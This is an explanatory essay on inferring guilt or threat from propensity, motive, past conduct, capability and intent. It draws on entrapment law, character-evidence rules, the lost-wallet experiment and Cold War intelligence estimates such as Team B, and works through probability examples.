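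| Bribe offered | Officials who accept | Would have taken a real bribe | Would never have taken one | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| $5,000 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| $50,000 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 10% |

The only additional people the larger bribes catch are officials who would otherwise have stayed honest for their whole careers. Posner made the same point in *Hollingsworth* when he wrote that a greater inducement weakens the inference that the person was predisposed. An official who turns down $50,000, however, gives stronger evidence of honesty than one who turns down $500, who may just be waiting for a better offer.

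The table also shows why the objective test is relevant even to a court that cares only about the defendant's propensity. If an ordinary person would probably accept an offer, accepting it does little to distinguish the defendant from anyone else. But courts have no such figures, because nobody makes the same offer to 1,000 ordinary people. A judge or jury has to guess how many would accept.

One proposed solution is a "market test", under which agents may offer no more than real criminals would pay. McAdams, who credits it to Ronald Allen, Melissa Luttrell and Anne Kreeger, thinks it doesn't go far enough, because a person's risk of offending depends on both preferences and opportunities. In his view, the court should also ask whether anyone would have offered *this* defendant the market price. Building owners who want to commit insurance fraud, for example, will not pay an amateur arsonist,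 since a clumsy fire could send them to prison. In the bribery example, if only 10 of the 20 corruptible officials would ever have met someone with a bribe to offer, the positive predictive value of even the $500 test would fall to 50 percent.

This reasoning is harder to accept when the crime is very dangerous. Hemant Lakhani agreed to sell missiles to an FBI agent posing as a terrorist. He failed to find any for almost a year, until undercover Russian operatives sold him a launcher that didn't work. He then appeared to test it by putting it on his shoulder backwards. A court sentenced him to 47 years. On Posner's view, he might have had a defence. McAdams suggests that courts could require proof of position for nonviolent crimes but not for violent ones. That would be a judgement about how much risk to tolerate, because an incapable person is no more likely to succeed at a violent crime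 than at a nonviolent one.

### Canada, England and Strasbourg

Canadian courts judge entrapment mainly by what the police did. In *Regina v Mack* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police entrap someone if they offer an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonable suspicion or a genuine inquiry, or if they have good grounds but go beyond offering an opportunity and induce the crime. To decide whether police induced the crime, a court considers what an average person who was not predisposed would have done, so the defendant's own predisposition is irrelevant at that stage. *Online Entrapment* (2023) notes that American prosecutors must disprove entrapment beyond reasonable doubt. In Canada, the accused must prove it on the balance of probabilities, and a judge who finds entrapment halts the case.

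The Canadian court objected to police "randomly" testing people's virtue, partly because such tests may draw in people with no other involvement in crime. In *R. v. Ahmad* (2020), it kept both parts of the rule and found that police had entrapped only one of two men they had telephoned to ask for drugs. The rule is looser for businesses. In *R. v. Clothier* (2011), the Ontario Court of Appeal allowed officials to send test shoppers into stores at random if they acted in good faith.

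English judges can also halt a prosecution. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords asked whether the police had done more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime, and held that a defendant's criminal record does not excuse improper pressure. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether entrapment made the trial unfair. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), two undercover officers had asked a man with no criminal record to get them heroin. The court found a violation of his right to a fair trial because the officers had not investigated in an "essentially passive" way and nothing suggested that he would have committed the crime without them.

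### Integrity tests on police officers

Police departments also stage temptations for their own staff. The New York Police Department expanded its programme in the 1990s, around the time of the Mollen Commission, which investigated officers who robbed and protected drug dealers. In a typical test, investigators leave cash in what looks like a dealer's flat, send officers there and record what they do. *Random* tests can involve any officer, while *targeted* tests involve officers who have drawn complaints and often imitate the situation in the complaint.

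A police department can better estimate how common theft is among its officers by testing them at random, though targeting suspects is better for catching a particular thief. Suspects are more likely to be dishonest, so a high failure rate in targeted tests is weak evidence about other officers. Overall failure rates can also be misleading if the department counts as failures officers who handled the money honestly but filled in the wrong form.

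Journalists have published some of the clearest figures. In 1974, ABC News had people hand apparently lost wallets to 31 police officers in Miami, and nine kept the money. When ABC repeated the test in New York and Los Angeles in 2001, all 40 officers turned the wallets in. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the cities and decades also differed, so it can't be attributed to the officers' honesty alone. Even 40 passes out of 40 can't rule out a theft rate of about 7 percent.

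By 2001, many officers also knew that a lost wallet might be a test. An officer who suspects every wallet will hand in the real ones too, which is what the department wants. The test still predicts that officer's ordinary behaviour, although the honesty may depend on continued testing. If officers can tell staged wallets from real ones, the results are misleading because the department catches mainly careless thieves.

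### The lost-wallet experiment

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger lost-wallet experiment by economists. Assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, police stations and other public places in 355 cities in 40 countries. They told the person at the desk that they had found the wallet in the street, then left it there. Each wallet was transparent and held business cards with an email address, and most also held a key. Some contained no money and others the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner.

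People were more likely to report the wallets with money, which would not be expected if larger sums were always more tempting. The average reporting rate was 40 percent without money and 51 percent with it, and the rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried $94.15. The reporting rate in those three countries was 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger.

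The comparison with empty wallets doesn't test only honesty, because someone who ignores an empty wallet may just be lazy. But keeping either sum would be theft, and people were still more likely to report a wallet with the larger one. Cohn and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that people cared about the owner, since they were more likely to report a wallet that contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner. The other is that people disliked seeing themselves as thieves, and in surveys they said that keeping a wallet with more money would feel more like stealing.

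Failing to email a lost wallet's owner is an imperfect sign of dishonesty. A later replication in China found that many people who had not emailed were keeping the wallet safe for its owner. The original experiment used at most about $94, so it can't show what people would do with $10,000.

The bribery table is based on the assumption that anyone who would take a small sum would also take a larger one. That assumption is false for lost wallets, at least over this range, so a department that put more money in its test wallets to make them more tempting might catch fewer thieves. It also couldn't rely on expert advice about how much to use. Cohn and colleagues asked economists and members of the public to predict the results, and both groups wrongly expected people to return fewer of the wallets that held more money.

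## What may be inferred from means, motive, opportunity and past conduct?

An undercover officer who offers a bribe sees who takes it, but after most crimes police have to infer who committed them. They often start by asking who had the means, the motive and the opportunity. Means correspond to capability, but include tools as well as skills. A motive is a reason to commit a particular crime, such as a debt or a grudge. It differs from a propensity because most people who would gain from a relative's death would never kill anyone.

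Prosecutors usually have to prove that a defendant intended the crime, but they seldom have to prove a motive. Canada's highest court explained this in *Lewis v R* (1979). James Lewis had posted an electric kettle rigged with dynamite, which killed a married couple. Prosecutors said that Santa Tatlay, a parent of one of the victims, had hired him. Lewis said that Tatlay had tricked him into posting it. The trial judge gave the jury no guidance about motive. The highest court held that this was not a mistake, because motive is evidence and not part of the crime's definition. A proven motive can help show who committed a crime and whether it was intentional, and a proven lack of motive counts in the defendant's favour.

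In a passage reproduced in Alexi's *The difference between motive and intent*, Justice Brian Dickson treated intent as the choice to use certain means to get a certain result, and motive as whatever prompts that choice. A clerk who moves a customer's money into her own account to pay for her son's operation intends to steal, even if her motive is sympathetic. Hate crime laws are a partial exception, because under them an offender's motive can increase the sentence.

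### Narrowing the field of suspects

Suppose that someone in a town of 100,000 people commits a murder. One resident in 50 had the means, one in 100 had a motive and one in 10 had the opportunity. If the three are independent of one another, the share of innocent residents who meet all three conditions is

1/50 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/50,000

so we would expect about two of them in the town. Suppose also that the murderer lives there and meets all three conditions. If police check a resident at random and find that she meets them too, the probability that she is guilty is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about one third.

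The three conditions have raised the probability that she is guilty from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3, so she is still twice as likely to be innocent as guilty. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that only one innocent person in 50,000 would meet all three, but that figure is not the probability that she is innocent. If she also matches a trace at the scene that one innocent person in 1,000 would match, the expected number of innocent people who fit all the evidence falls from 2 to 0.002, and the probability that she is guilty rises to 99.8 percent.

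Multiplying the three fractions gives the wrong answer if the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose that the victim owned a factory and died there from a chemical used in its work. His employees knew how to handle the chemical, were often in the building and resented their pay. Half of the people with the means might then have had the opportunity, and one in ten of the people with both might have had a motive. The expected number of innocent matches becomes

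100,000 × 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 100

and the probability that any one of them is guilty falls to about 1 percent. The town as a whole can still have the same shares of people with the means, a motive and the opportunity. If everyone with a motive also had the other two, there would be about 1,000 innocent matches.

A motive is also weaker evidence when police choose a suspect first and then look for any motive he might have. In the original example, about 200 innocent residents had both the means and the opportunity. Suppose police pick one resident who had both and search his letters, bank statements and past quarrels for a reason to kill. They would accept any of 30 motives, including jealousy, inheritance and fear of blackmail, each of which applies to one innocent person in 100. If the motives are independent, the chance that an innocent person has at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent.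 About 52 of the 200 would have a motive, so finding one raises the probability of guilt only to about 1 in 53. If police had decided beforehand which motive to look for, finding it would have raised the probability to 1 in 3.

In a homicide case, the Supreme Court of Canada (1938) warned judges not to admit past incidents between two people as evidence of motive if the incidents were only part of the history of their relationship and could not reasonably explain the killing.

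### The American ban on reasoning from character

Means, motive and opportunity concern the crime under investigation. Courts are much warier of evidence about what the defendant did on other occasions. The main American rule is Rule 404 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). Part (a) bars using evidence of a person's character to prove that the person acted in line with it on a particular occasion. Part (b)(1) bars using evidence of other crimes or wrongs to prove character for that purpose. At a clerk's trial for stealing from the bank's safe, a prosecutor can't use her earlier theft from a shop to suggest that she is the kind of person who steals.

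Part (b)(2) allows the prosecutor to use evidence of other crimes for a different purpose, such as proving motive, opportunity, intent, preparation, plan, knowledge, identity, or the absence of a mistake or accident. If the clerk stole a key to the safe the week before, that theft is evidence of opportunity. If she had taken money from a customer who was about to check his account, her need to replace it is evidence of motive. The judge may still exclude this evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Since 2020, prosecutors have also had to explain before trial, normally in writing, which permitted purpose the evidence serves and how.

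The ban has other limits. A defendant may offer evidence of her good character, although the prosecutor may then rebut it. Character evidence is also allowed when character is itself the issue, as predisposition is in an entrapment case. Rule 406 permits evidence of *habit*, meaning a person's regular response to a specific, repeated situation. The rule's official commentary gives the example of someone who always takes a certain staircase two steps at a time. This resembles the psychologists' finding that people behave much more predictably when the same situation recurs than across different situations.

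Lawyers often use the permitted purposes. *Character Assassination*, a law review article, cites a finding that Rule 404(b) has produced more published opinions than any other subsection of the rules. Evidence offered for some of these purposes can still depend on the banned inference. Suppose police find drugs in a hidden compartment of a man's car, and he says he didn't know they were there. An earlier conviction for using the same kind of compartment is good evidence that he knew about this one. A conviction for selling drugs on a street corner suggests knowledge only if the jury assumes that someone who sold drugs before is probably doing it again.

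### The brides in the bath

The 1915 English murder trial of George Joseph Smith is the classic example of using other crimes as evidence without arguing from character. According to *The Brides in the Bath* (Brooke, 2016), Smith married eight women, three of whom drowned in the bath: Bessie Mundy in 1912, Alice Burnham in 1913 and Margaret Lofty in 1914. Each had made a will in his favour, and he had taken each to a doctor shortly before her death with a story about fits, headaches or frailty. Burnham's brother read a newspaper report of Lofty's death, noticed the resemblance and went to the police.

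Smith stood trial only for Mundy's murder. He had a motive and the opportunity, but nobody established how he had done it. The prosecution's pathologist found no sign that he had knocked the women out. Police tested whether he could have drowned them by suddenly pulling their ankles, and nearly drowned a policewoman. Considered alone, Mundy's death could have been an accident. The judge allowed the prosecution to present evidence of the other two deaths to rebut that explanation, but not to show that Smith was the sort of man who murders his wives. The jury convicted him after 22 minutes.

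The appeal court relied on an 1894 ruling, *Makin*, about a couple with babies' bodies buried in their garden. Under the key passage, which Harvard's *Rex v. Smith* reprints, prosecutors may use a defendant's other crimes to show that an apparent accident was deliberate, but not to argue that his character makes him likely to be guilty.

This second kind of argument is now known as the *doctrine of chances*. Suppose that one bride in 10,000 drowns accidentally in the bath within a few years of her wedding. If the deaths are independent, the chance that accidents will kill three of a man's eight wives is about

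56 × (1/10,000)³ ≈ 1 in 18 billion

where 56 is the number of ways to choose three wives out of eight. The starting figure is invented, but even a much higher one would make three accidents very hard to believe.

The assumption of independence was also a weak point in the case against Sally Clark, whom an English jury convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, which he got by squaring an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for a single death. Squaring treats the deaths as independent, but a family that has lost one baby may be at higher risk of losing another because of its genes or conditions in the home. The jury also needed to compare the chance of two cot deaths with the chance of two murders, since mothers very rarely murder two babies either. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions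 in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results, but it also criticised the statistic.

The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried, quoted on the Harvard page, defends the doctrine with *United States v. Woods*, in which prosecutors accused a woman of suffocating a child. Over 25 years, children in her care had suffered 20 episodes of cyanosis, in which the skin turns blue from lack of oxygen. Imwinkelried argues that jurors can judge whether so many accidents are plausible without first judging her character.

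He is right about that step, but it shows only that at least one of the episodes was probably not an accident. To conclude that the death on trial was deliberate, jurors need either evidence specific to that death or the assumption that someone who would do this once would do it again. That assumption is a judgement of propensity. The gap between these two conclusions is small in Smith's case, because Mundy's will and her visit to the doctor so closely matched the circumstances of the other deaths.

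### Exceptions for sexual offences

Congress lifted the American ban on propensity evidence for sexual offences. Under Rules 413 and 414, a federal court trying someone for sexual assault or child molestation may admit evidence that the defendant committed other offences of the same kind, and the jury may use it to infer propensity. Rule 415 does the same for civil claims. Federal Evidence Review notes that Congress wrote the three rules itself, outside the usual rulemaking process. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended different wording, but Congress's version took effect in July 1995.

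One argument for these exceptions is that there is often little other evidence. *The Significant Probative Value*, an article on Australian law, points out that child sexual abuse usually happens in secret and that victims often take a long time to report it. A jury may then have little evidence except the complainant's word against the accused's.

### England and Australia

In England and Wales, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows prosecutors to use evidence of a defendant's bad character if it is relevant to an important matter in dispute, including whether the defendant has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged. Prosecutors could therefore put the clerk's earlier thefts before an English jury for the purpose that Rule 404 forbids. If the defence applies to exclude the evidence, the judge must do so if it would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of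 Appeal said that a single earlier conviction often won't show a propensity, unless the behaviour was unusual, and that prosecutors should not use a record to strengthen a weak case.

Australian courts use an intermediate test, which the High Court explained in *Hughes v The Queen* (2017). Evidence of a tendency must have "significant probative value", meaning that it could make a disputed fact significantly more or less likely. In a criminal trial, its probative value also had to substantially outweigh any prejudicial effect on the defendant, a requirement that New South Wales relaxed in 2020.

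Robert Hughes, a television actor, faced 11 charges of sexual offences against five girls under 16. The acts and settings differed, but the trial judge let the jury treat most of the girls' accounts as evidence that Hughes had a general tendency to take sexual advantage of underage girls when he had the chance. The jury convicted him on ten charges. Hughes argued that the incidents were too dissimilar to support one another. The University of Melbourne's *Hughes v The Queen* reports that the High Court rejected this argument by four votes to three.

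The majority's reasoning depended on what was in dispute. If the only dispute is who committed a crime, a tendency that thousands of people share does little to identify the defendant, and prosecutors will almost certainly need a close similarity between the crimes. Hughes disputed whether the offences had happened at all, so it did not matter how many other people shared the alleged tendency. The jury had to decide whether each girl had invented her account or misunderstood what he did, and both explanations became less likely if he was sexually interested in children and acted on it.

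### How much does a record predict?

One reason to exclude past conduct is that it may be a poor guide to whether someone committed a particular crime. Australia's Law Reform Commission took this view in 1985, according to the country's High Court. The commission relied on psychological research that, like Mischel's review, found that broad traits such as honesty poorly predict what a person will do.

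Reoffending records allow a more direct test. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics tracked prisoners released in 15 states in 1994. Within three years, police had arrested 5.3 percent of the 9,691 male sex offenders for a new sex crime, compared with 1.3 percent of the other prisoners. The sex offenders were about four times as likely as the others to have such an arrest, though most had none. The gap would probably be wider if the comparison group had never been to prison. As in the COMPAS dispute, arrests are an imperfect measure of offending.

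For a jury, the ratio matters more than the rate of 5.3 percent. A record is very weak evidence by itself, but it can make a large difference to a case that is already close. Suppose that a suspect's record makes him four times as likely as anyone else in the town of 100,000 to have committed the crime. With no other evidence, the probability of his guilt is only about 1 in 25,000. If he also meets the three independent conditions of means, motive and opportunity, the probability is 4 ÷ (4 + 2), or two thirds, compared with one third without the record.

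The ratio also varies with the type of crime. A later study by the same bureau followed prisoners released in 2005. Within five years, police had arrested about 33 percent of the violent offenders for a new violent crime, compared with about 29 percent of the property offenders and 25 percent of the drug offenders. A record of violence thus did little to show which former prisoners would be arrested for another violent crime. These figures give some support to treating sexual offences differently, even though sex offenders reoffend less often than most people expect.

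Jurors can still misuse an accurate ratio if they don't know how police found the defendant. They tend to assume that police had good grounds to suspect him. If detectives picked him out because of his record, jurors who then hear about the record as though it were new evidence will count it twice.

### Do jurors give it too much weight?

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the leading modern statement of the American position, the U.S. Supreme Court relies less on the idea that character predicts conduct poorly than on the danger that jurors will misuse the evidence. The Court quotes an earlier ruling that character is not irrelevant but "is said to weigh too much with the jury".

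Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight involving at least one gunshot. Prosecutors charged him with assault and with possessing a gun after a conviction for a serious crime. He offered to admit that he had such a conviction, so that the jury wouldn't learn that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The prosecutor refused, the judge let the jury see the record, and the jury convicted him on every charge. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the judge should have accepted the offer. The admission would have proved everything the law required about his past, without encouraging the jury to reason that he had attacked someone before and had probably done so again.

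The Court described two errors. Jurors may overestimate how much a past crime raises the probability of guilt, or they may convict despite their doubts because they think a bad person deserves punishment anyway. The second error can occur even if they judge the probability correctly. Suppose jurors normally convict only when they are 95 percent sure, but accept 80 percent when the defendant has a violent past. Of the defendants they convict when only 80 percent sure, one in five will be innocent.

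Experiments confirm that a record affects verdicts. In 1985, Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks gave mock jurors written accounts of a trial. About three-quarters voted to convict when the defendant had a previous conviction for the same crime, compared with just over 40 percent when they read of no record. Wissler and Saks told them to use the record only to judge whether he was a believable witness, but it did not affect how believable they found him, so they were evidently using it for something else.

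This experiment shows that such instructions don't work well, but not that the jurors overreacted. A previous conviction for the same kind of crime is some evidence of guilt, so even a rational jury would convict more often after hearing about it. To measure overreaction, researchers would need to know how much more often a rational jury would convict, and a fictional case has no correct answer.

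A larger experiment found little sign of unfair prejudice. For an Australian inquiry into child sexual abuse, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2016) showed versions of a videotaped trial to 1,029 people in 90 mock juries. Juries were more likely to convict when they heard from several complainants than from one, but their verdicts still reflected the strength of the evidence on each charge. The result applies best to trials like Hughes's, in which several people make allegations about the same man. It is less relevant when the evidence is an old conviction for an unrelated assault.

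Theodore Eisenberg and Valerie Hans (2009) examined more than 300 real American trials and found that learning about a defendant's record seemed to matter mainly when the other evidence was weak. Sensible jurors would also be most influenced by a record in close cases, so this doesn't prove prejudice. But it means that a record has the most influence when an innocent defendant has the least other evidence to overcome.

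Some of the unfairness would remain even if jurors weighed every fact correctly. As the High Court of Australia points out, a defendant may have to answer allegations about uncharged conduct from many years ago. Witnesses who could have helped him may since have died or forgotten what happened.

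## Should an adversary be judged by its capabilities or its intentions?

Detectives ask about means, motive and opportunity after a crime. Intelligence agencies ask similar questions about attacks that haven't happened yet, and usually reduce them to two: what an adversary could do, and what it intends to do. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer wrote this approach as an equation:

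Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

*Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) shows that British and American agencies were assessing threats this way long before Singer, whose version was just easier to remember. It also quotes the security scholar Richard Betts, who wrote in 1998 that the threat is zero if either factor is zero.

Singer tried to explain why disarmament was so difficult. Each side in the Cold War took the other's weapons as a sign of hostile intent, which kept tension high, and neither would disarm until tension fell. Greenhough writes in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer concluded states should hand their weapons over to the United Nations. They never did, and she points out that the Soviet threat ended because intent changed when the Soviet Union collapsed. But Russia kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so the threat could return as soon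 as relations worsened.

### Does it make sense to multiply?

Multiplication is exactly right under one interpretation. If intent means the probability that an adversary attempts an attack, and capability means the probability that the attempt succeeds, then

P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Analysts rarely have such probabilities, so they may rate each factor on a scale instead. The ranking of two adversaries can then depend on how the analysts number the scale.

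| Scale | Adversary A | Adversary B | Greater threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 × 2 = 20 | 6 × 3 = 18 | A |
| 0 to 9 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 5 × 2 = 10 | B |

The second row subtracts one from every rating, but the adversaries are the same. Multiplying ratings is meaningful only if zero means none and 6 means three times as much as 2, and nobody knows how to measure intent that way.

Capability and intent also affect each other. A government that plans a war builds weapons for it, and one that already has a strong army may find war more tempting. An analyst who is unsure about both will therefore misjudge the risk of a successful attack by estimating each separately and multiplying the results. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be peaceful and weak or hostile and rearming. If it is peaceful, it has no chance of attacking, and an attack would have a 20 percent chance of success. If it is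 hostile, it has a 40 percent chance of attacking, and an attack would have an 80 percent chance of success. The probability of a successful attack is ½ × 0.4 × 0.8, or 16 percent. Averaging each factor first gives 0.2 × 0.5, or only 10 percent.

Some analysts have added terms to the formula. *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) adds an adversary's authority to attack a particular target in a particular way, and Vandepeer notes that others add opportunity or vulnerability. Vandepeer himself objects that agencies developed the approach for states and then applied it to terrorists with little thought. An agency can count a state's tanks, but it had very little to count in the case of the four men who attacked London's transport system in 2005 with home-made bombs.

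### The case for counting weapons

Armed forces take years to build and are hard to hide, whereas leaders can change their minds overnight. This is the main argument for preparing against what an adversary can do and ignoring what it seems to want.

The Cold War offers some support. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history for the CIA, describes how American agencies watched Soviet forces gather before the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, and around Poland in 1980 and 1981, when no invasion followed. The agencies could not say beforehand in any of the four cases whether Soviet leaders would use the forces.

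However, the agencies often got the weapons wrong too, especially when they had to forecast future numbers.

| Soviet weapons | American forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700 to 800 (made in 1955–57) | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 | Up to 500 (made in 1957) | 4 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 (made in 1960) | 709 at their peak |
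| Intercontinental missiles in mid-1970 | 400 to 700 (made in 1964) | 1,371 |

The first two errors came from a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst. Better photographs, from spy planes and later from satellites, corrected them. The last two had a different cause. By then the agencies could see existing missiles fairly well, but they thought Soviet leaders would be satisfied with a few hundred intercontinental missiles, which was enough to deter an attack. They also treated Europe and Asia as secondary theatres, although Soviet leaders could hardly consider NATO bases near their own borders secondary.

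An agency can count the weapons an adversary has today without knowing what the adversary wants. But to forecast how many there will be in five years, the agency has to estimate what the adversary intends to build, so it has to judge intentions even if it concentrates on capabilities.

### Worst cases and arms races

American estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean buying more defence than needed. That reasoning works for floods, but it is less suited to a rival state, which sees the other side's new missiles and responds to them.

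Suppose two states have 100 missiles each. In each round, both overestimate the other's arsenal by half and build enough missiles to match their estimate. Both have 150 missiles after the first round, 225 after the second and about 760 after the fifth, although neither wanted more than equality. This is an example of what political scientists call the *security dilemma*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

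Garthoff thinks American estimators rarely considered that US policies might be influencing the forces they were counting. In the 1970s, for example, some of them called the Soviet build-up of missiles and bombers unprecedented. The Soviet Union had added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before.

Each side also misread the other's confidence. In December 1980, the heads of American military intelligence said Soviet leaders were sure that the nuclear balance had shifted in their favour. The following year, Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO.

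### What counts as evidence of intent?

A country's statement that it wants peace is weak evidence of its intentions, because an aggressor would say the same. Many scholars therefore look for *costly signals*, which are actions that use up resources a state can't recover or that severely limit what it can do later. To be good evidence of peaceful intentions, such an action must also deter aggressors more than it deters peaceful states.

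Suppose an observer thinks a rival is as likely to be peaceful as aggressive. If 90 percent of both kinds of state would sign a declaration of friendship, a signature tells the observer nothing. But if 90 percent of peaceful states and only 10 percent of aggressive ones would scrap the tanks they need for an invasion, scrapping them raises the probability that the rival is peaceful to

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1)] = 90 percent

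In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Because the withdrawal reduced the Soviet capability for a surprise attack, it was also evidence about Soviet intentions.

A lack of hostile signals is harder to interpret. In most theories of signalling, states that don't want to fight pretend they do in order to get concessions. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) describes the reverse, where a state that is ready to fight acts as if it isn't, to catch the other side unprepared. Such a state has good reason to keep quiet, like the assassins who never threatened their targets.

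Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether officials really rely on costly signals. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American judgements of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. She compared three explanations:

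- The *behaviour thesis* is that observers infer intentions from costly actions other than arming or disarming, such as leaving a foreign war or joining a binding international organisation.
- The *capabilities thesis* is that they infer intentions from an adversary's armed forces, and especially from large changes in them.
- The *selective attention thesis*, her own, is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different evidence, depending on their expectations and their work.

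The third fitted the cases best. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions largely from weapons, which they put the most effort into tracking and knew the most about. Leaders relied on their own theories of how the adversary behaved and on vivid information, particularly their impressions from meeting its leaders. They sometimes ignored costly signals. A leader who already distrusted an adversary could dismiss a real concession as a trick or as a response to economic trouble at home.

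Personal impressions can be badly wrong. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed like a man who would keep his word. Six months later, Hitler broke their agreement and occupied Prague. Interviews seem to mislead clinicians in a similar way.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who judged the adversary's intentions correctly, so her study can't show which evidence is best. It does give a reason to be suspicious when an agency infers intentions from weapons, since the agency may focus on weapons mainly because it has so much information about them.

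### Team B

A board of outsiders who advised the president on intelligence thought the official estimates were underrating the Soviet threat. In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to an experiment in which three outside panels were given the same secret data and wrote rival assessments. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, covered Soviet objectives and is usually called Team B. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel acknowledged that the organisers had deliberately chosen members with a gloomy view of the Soviet threat.

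Team B argued that the agencies relied too much on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, and neglected what Soviet leaders wrote and did. It said the agencies had filled the gap with *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It warned that within ten years they might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West's vital interests by force.

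Few of Team B's specific claims proved correct. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It saw no sign that the economy was holding back the Soviet military effort, although Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending. Ten years later, Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament. Garthoff concludes that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

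He was not a neutral judge, since he had worked on CIA estimates and later helped negotiate arms limits with the Soviet Union. But he gives figures for many of his claims. He also agrees with Team B that mirror-imaging was a problem, and blames it for the low forecasts of Soviet medium-range forces. The official estimates were not reliably better. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the agencies' lowest forecast of Soviet warheads was too high.

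One of Team B's errors was logical. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound, and the panel treated this lack of evidence as ominous. If finding evidence of a weapon would make it more likely the weapon exists, then searching and finding nothing must make it less likely, if only slightly, and an analyst who counts both results as signs of danger can never learn that an adversary is harmless.

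Team B also inferred too much from Soviet military doctrine. An army that plans to win a nuclear war if one breaks out may have no wish to start one, so evidence that it plans to win is only weak evidence that it intends to attack first.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a Senate committee approved of using outside reviewers and praised the two panels on technical questions. But it found that the choice of members had determined Team B's conclusions in advance, and it thought both Team B and the agencies had paid too much attention to military hardware. Senator Gary Hart added that worst-case analysis could be useful, but a national estimate should mainly give the director's best judgement of what was likely to happen.

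### Cuba in 1962 and Israel in 1973

In September 1962, American intelligence agencies unanimously judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. As far as they knew, it had never stationed such missiles abroad, and doing so in Cuba seemed too risky. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in October, before the deployment was complete.

The agencies had relied on a clean record, but that record was weak evidence about a new situation, because the Soviet Union had never before had an ally 90 miles from Florida. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, later argued that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had made the real mistake, because the gamble failed much as the estimators would have expected. Kent may have been right about Khrushchev's judgement, but the estimators' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, wise or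 not.

The Air Force's intelligence staff had predicted a crisis around this time because it expected Soviet leaders to exploit their growing strength. Garthoff points out that the crisis came instead from Soviet weakness. The United States had far more missiles that could reach its rival, and putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way to narrow the gap. A lack of capability can therefore make an adversary more willing to take risks.

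Israel's military intelligence made a different mistake in 1973. It believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the long-range aircraft and missiles to counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. In early October it saw both armies massing near the front lines and knew that Soviet advisers' families were leaving, but its head still considered war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

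The Israelis were right that Egypt could not retake the whole Sinai peninsula by force. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted only to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land on the other side and force negotiations, and his army was strong enough for that. Israeli analysts had inferred Egypt's intent from its capability, but they had measured that capability against the wrong goal. Israel had also called up some reserves in the spring for an attack that never came, which made another expensive mobilisation harder to justify.

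Singer's formula offers little protection against this kind of mistake, because the product is most sensitive to error in whichever factor seems close to zero. If analysts put the chance that an enemy attacks at 1 percent when it is really 20 percent, they understate the threat by a factor of 20. If they put the chance that the attack succeeds at 80 percent, that estimate can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

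### Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, American agencies correctly judged that Russia intended to attack, and they had better evidence than troop numbers. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* reports that, according to the agencies, Russian commanders had received orders to go ahead, and President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided on war.

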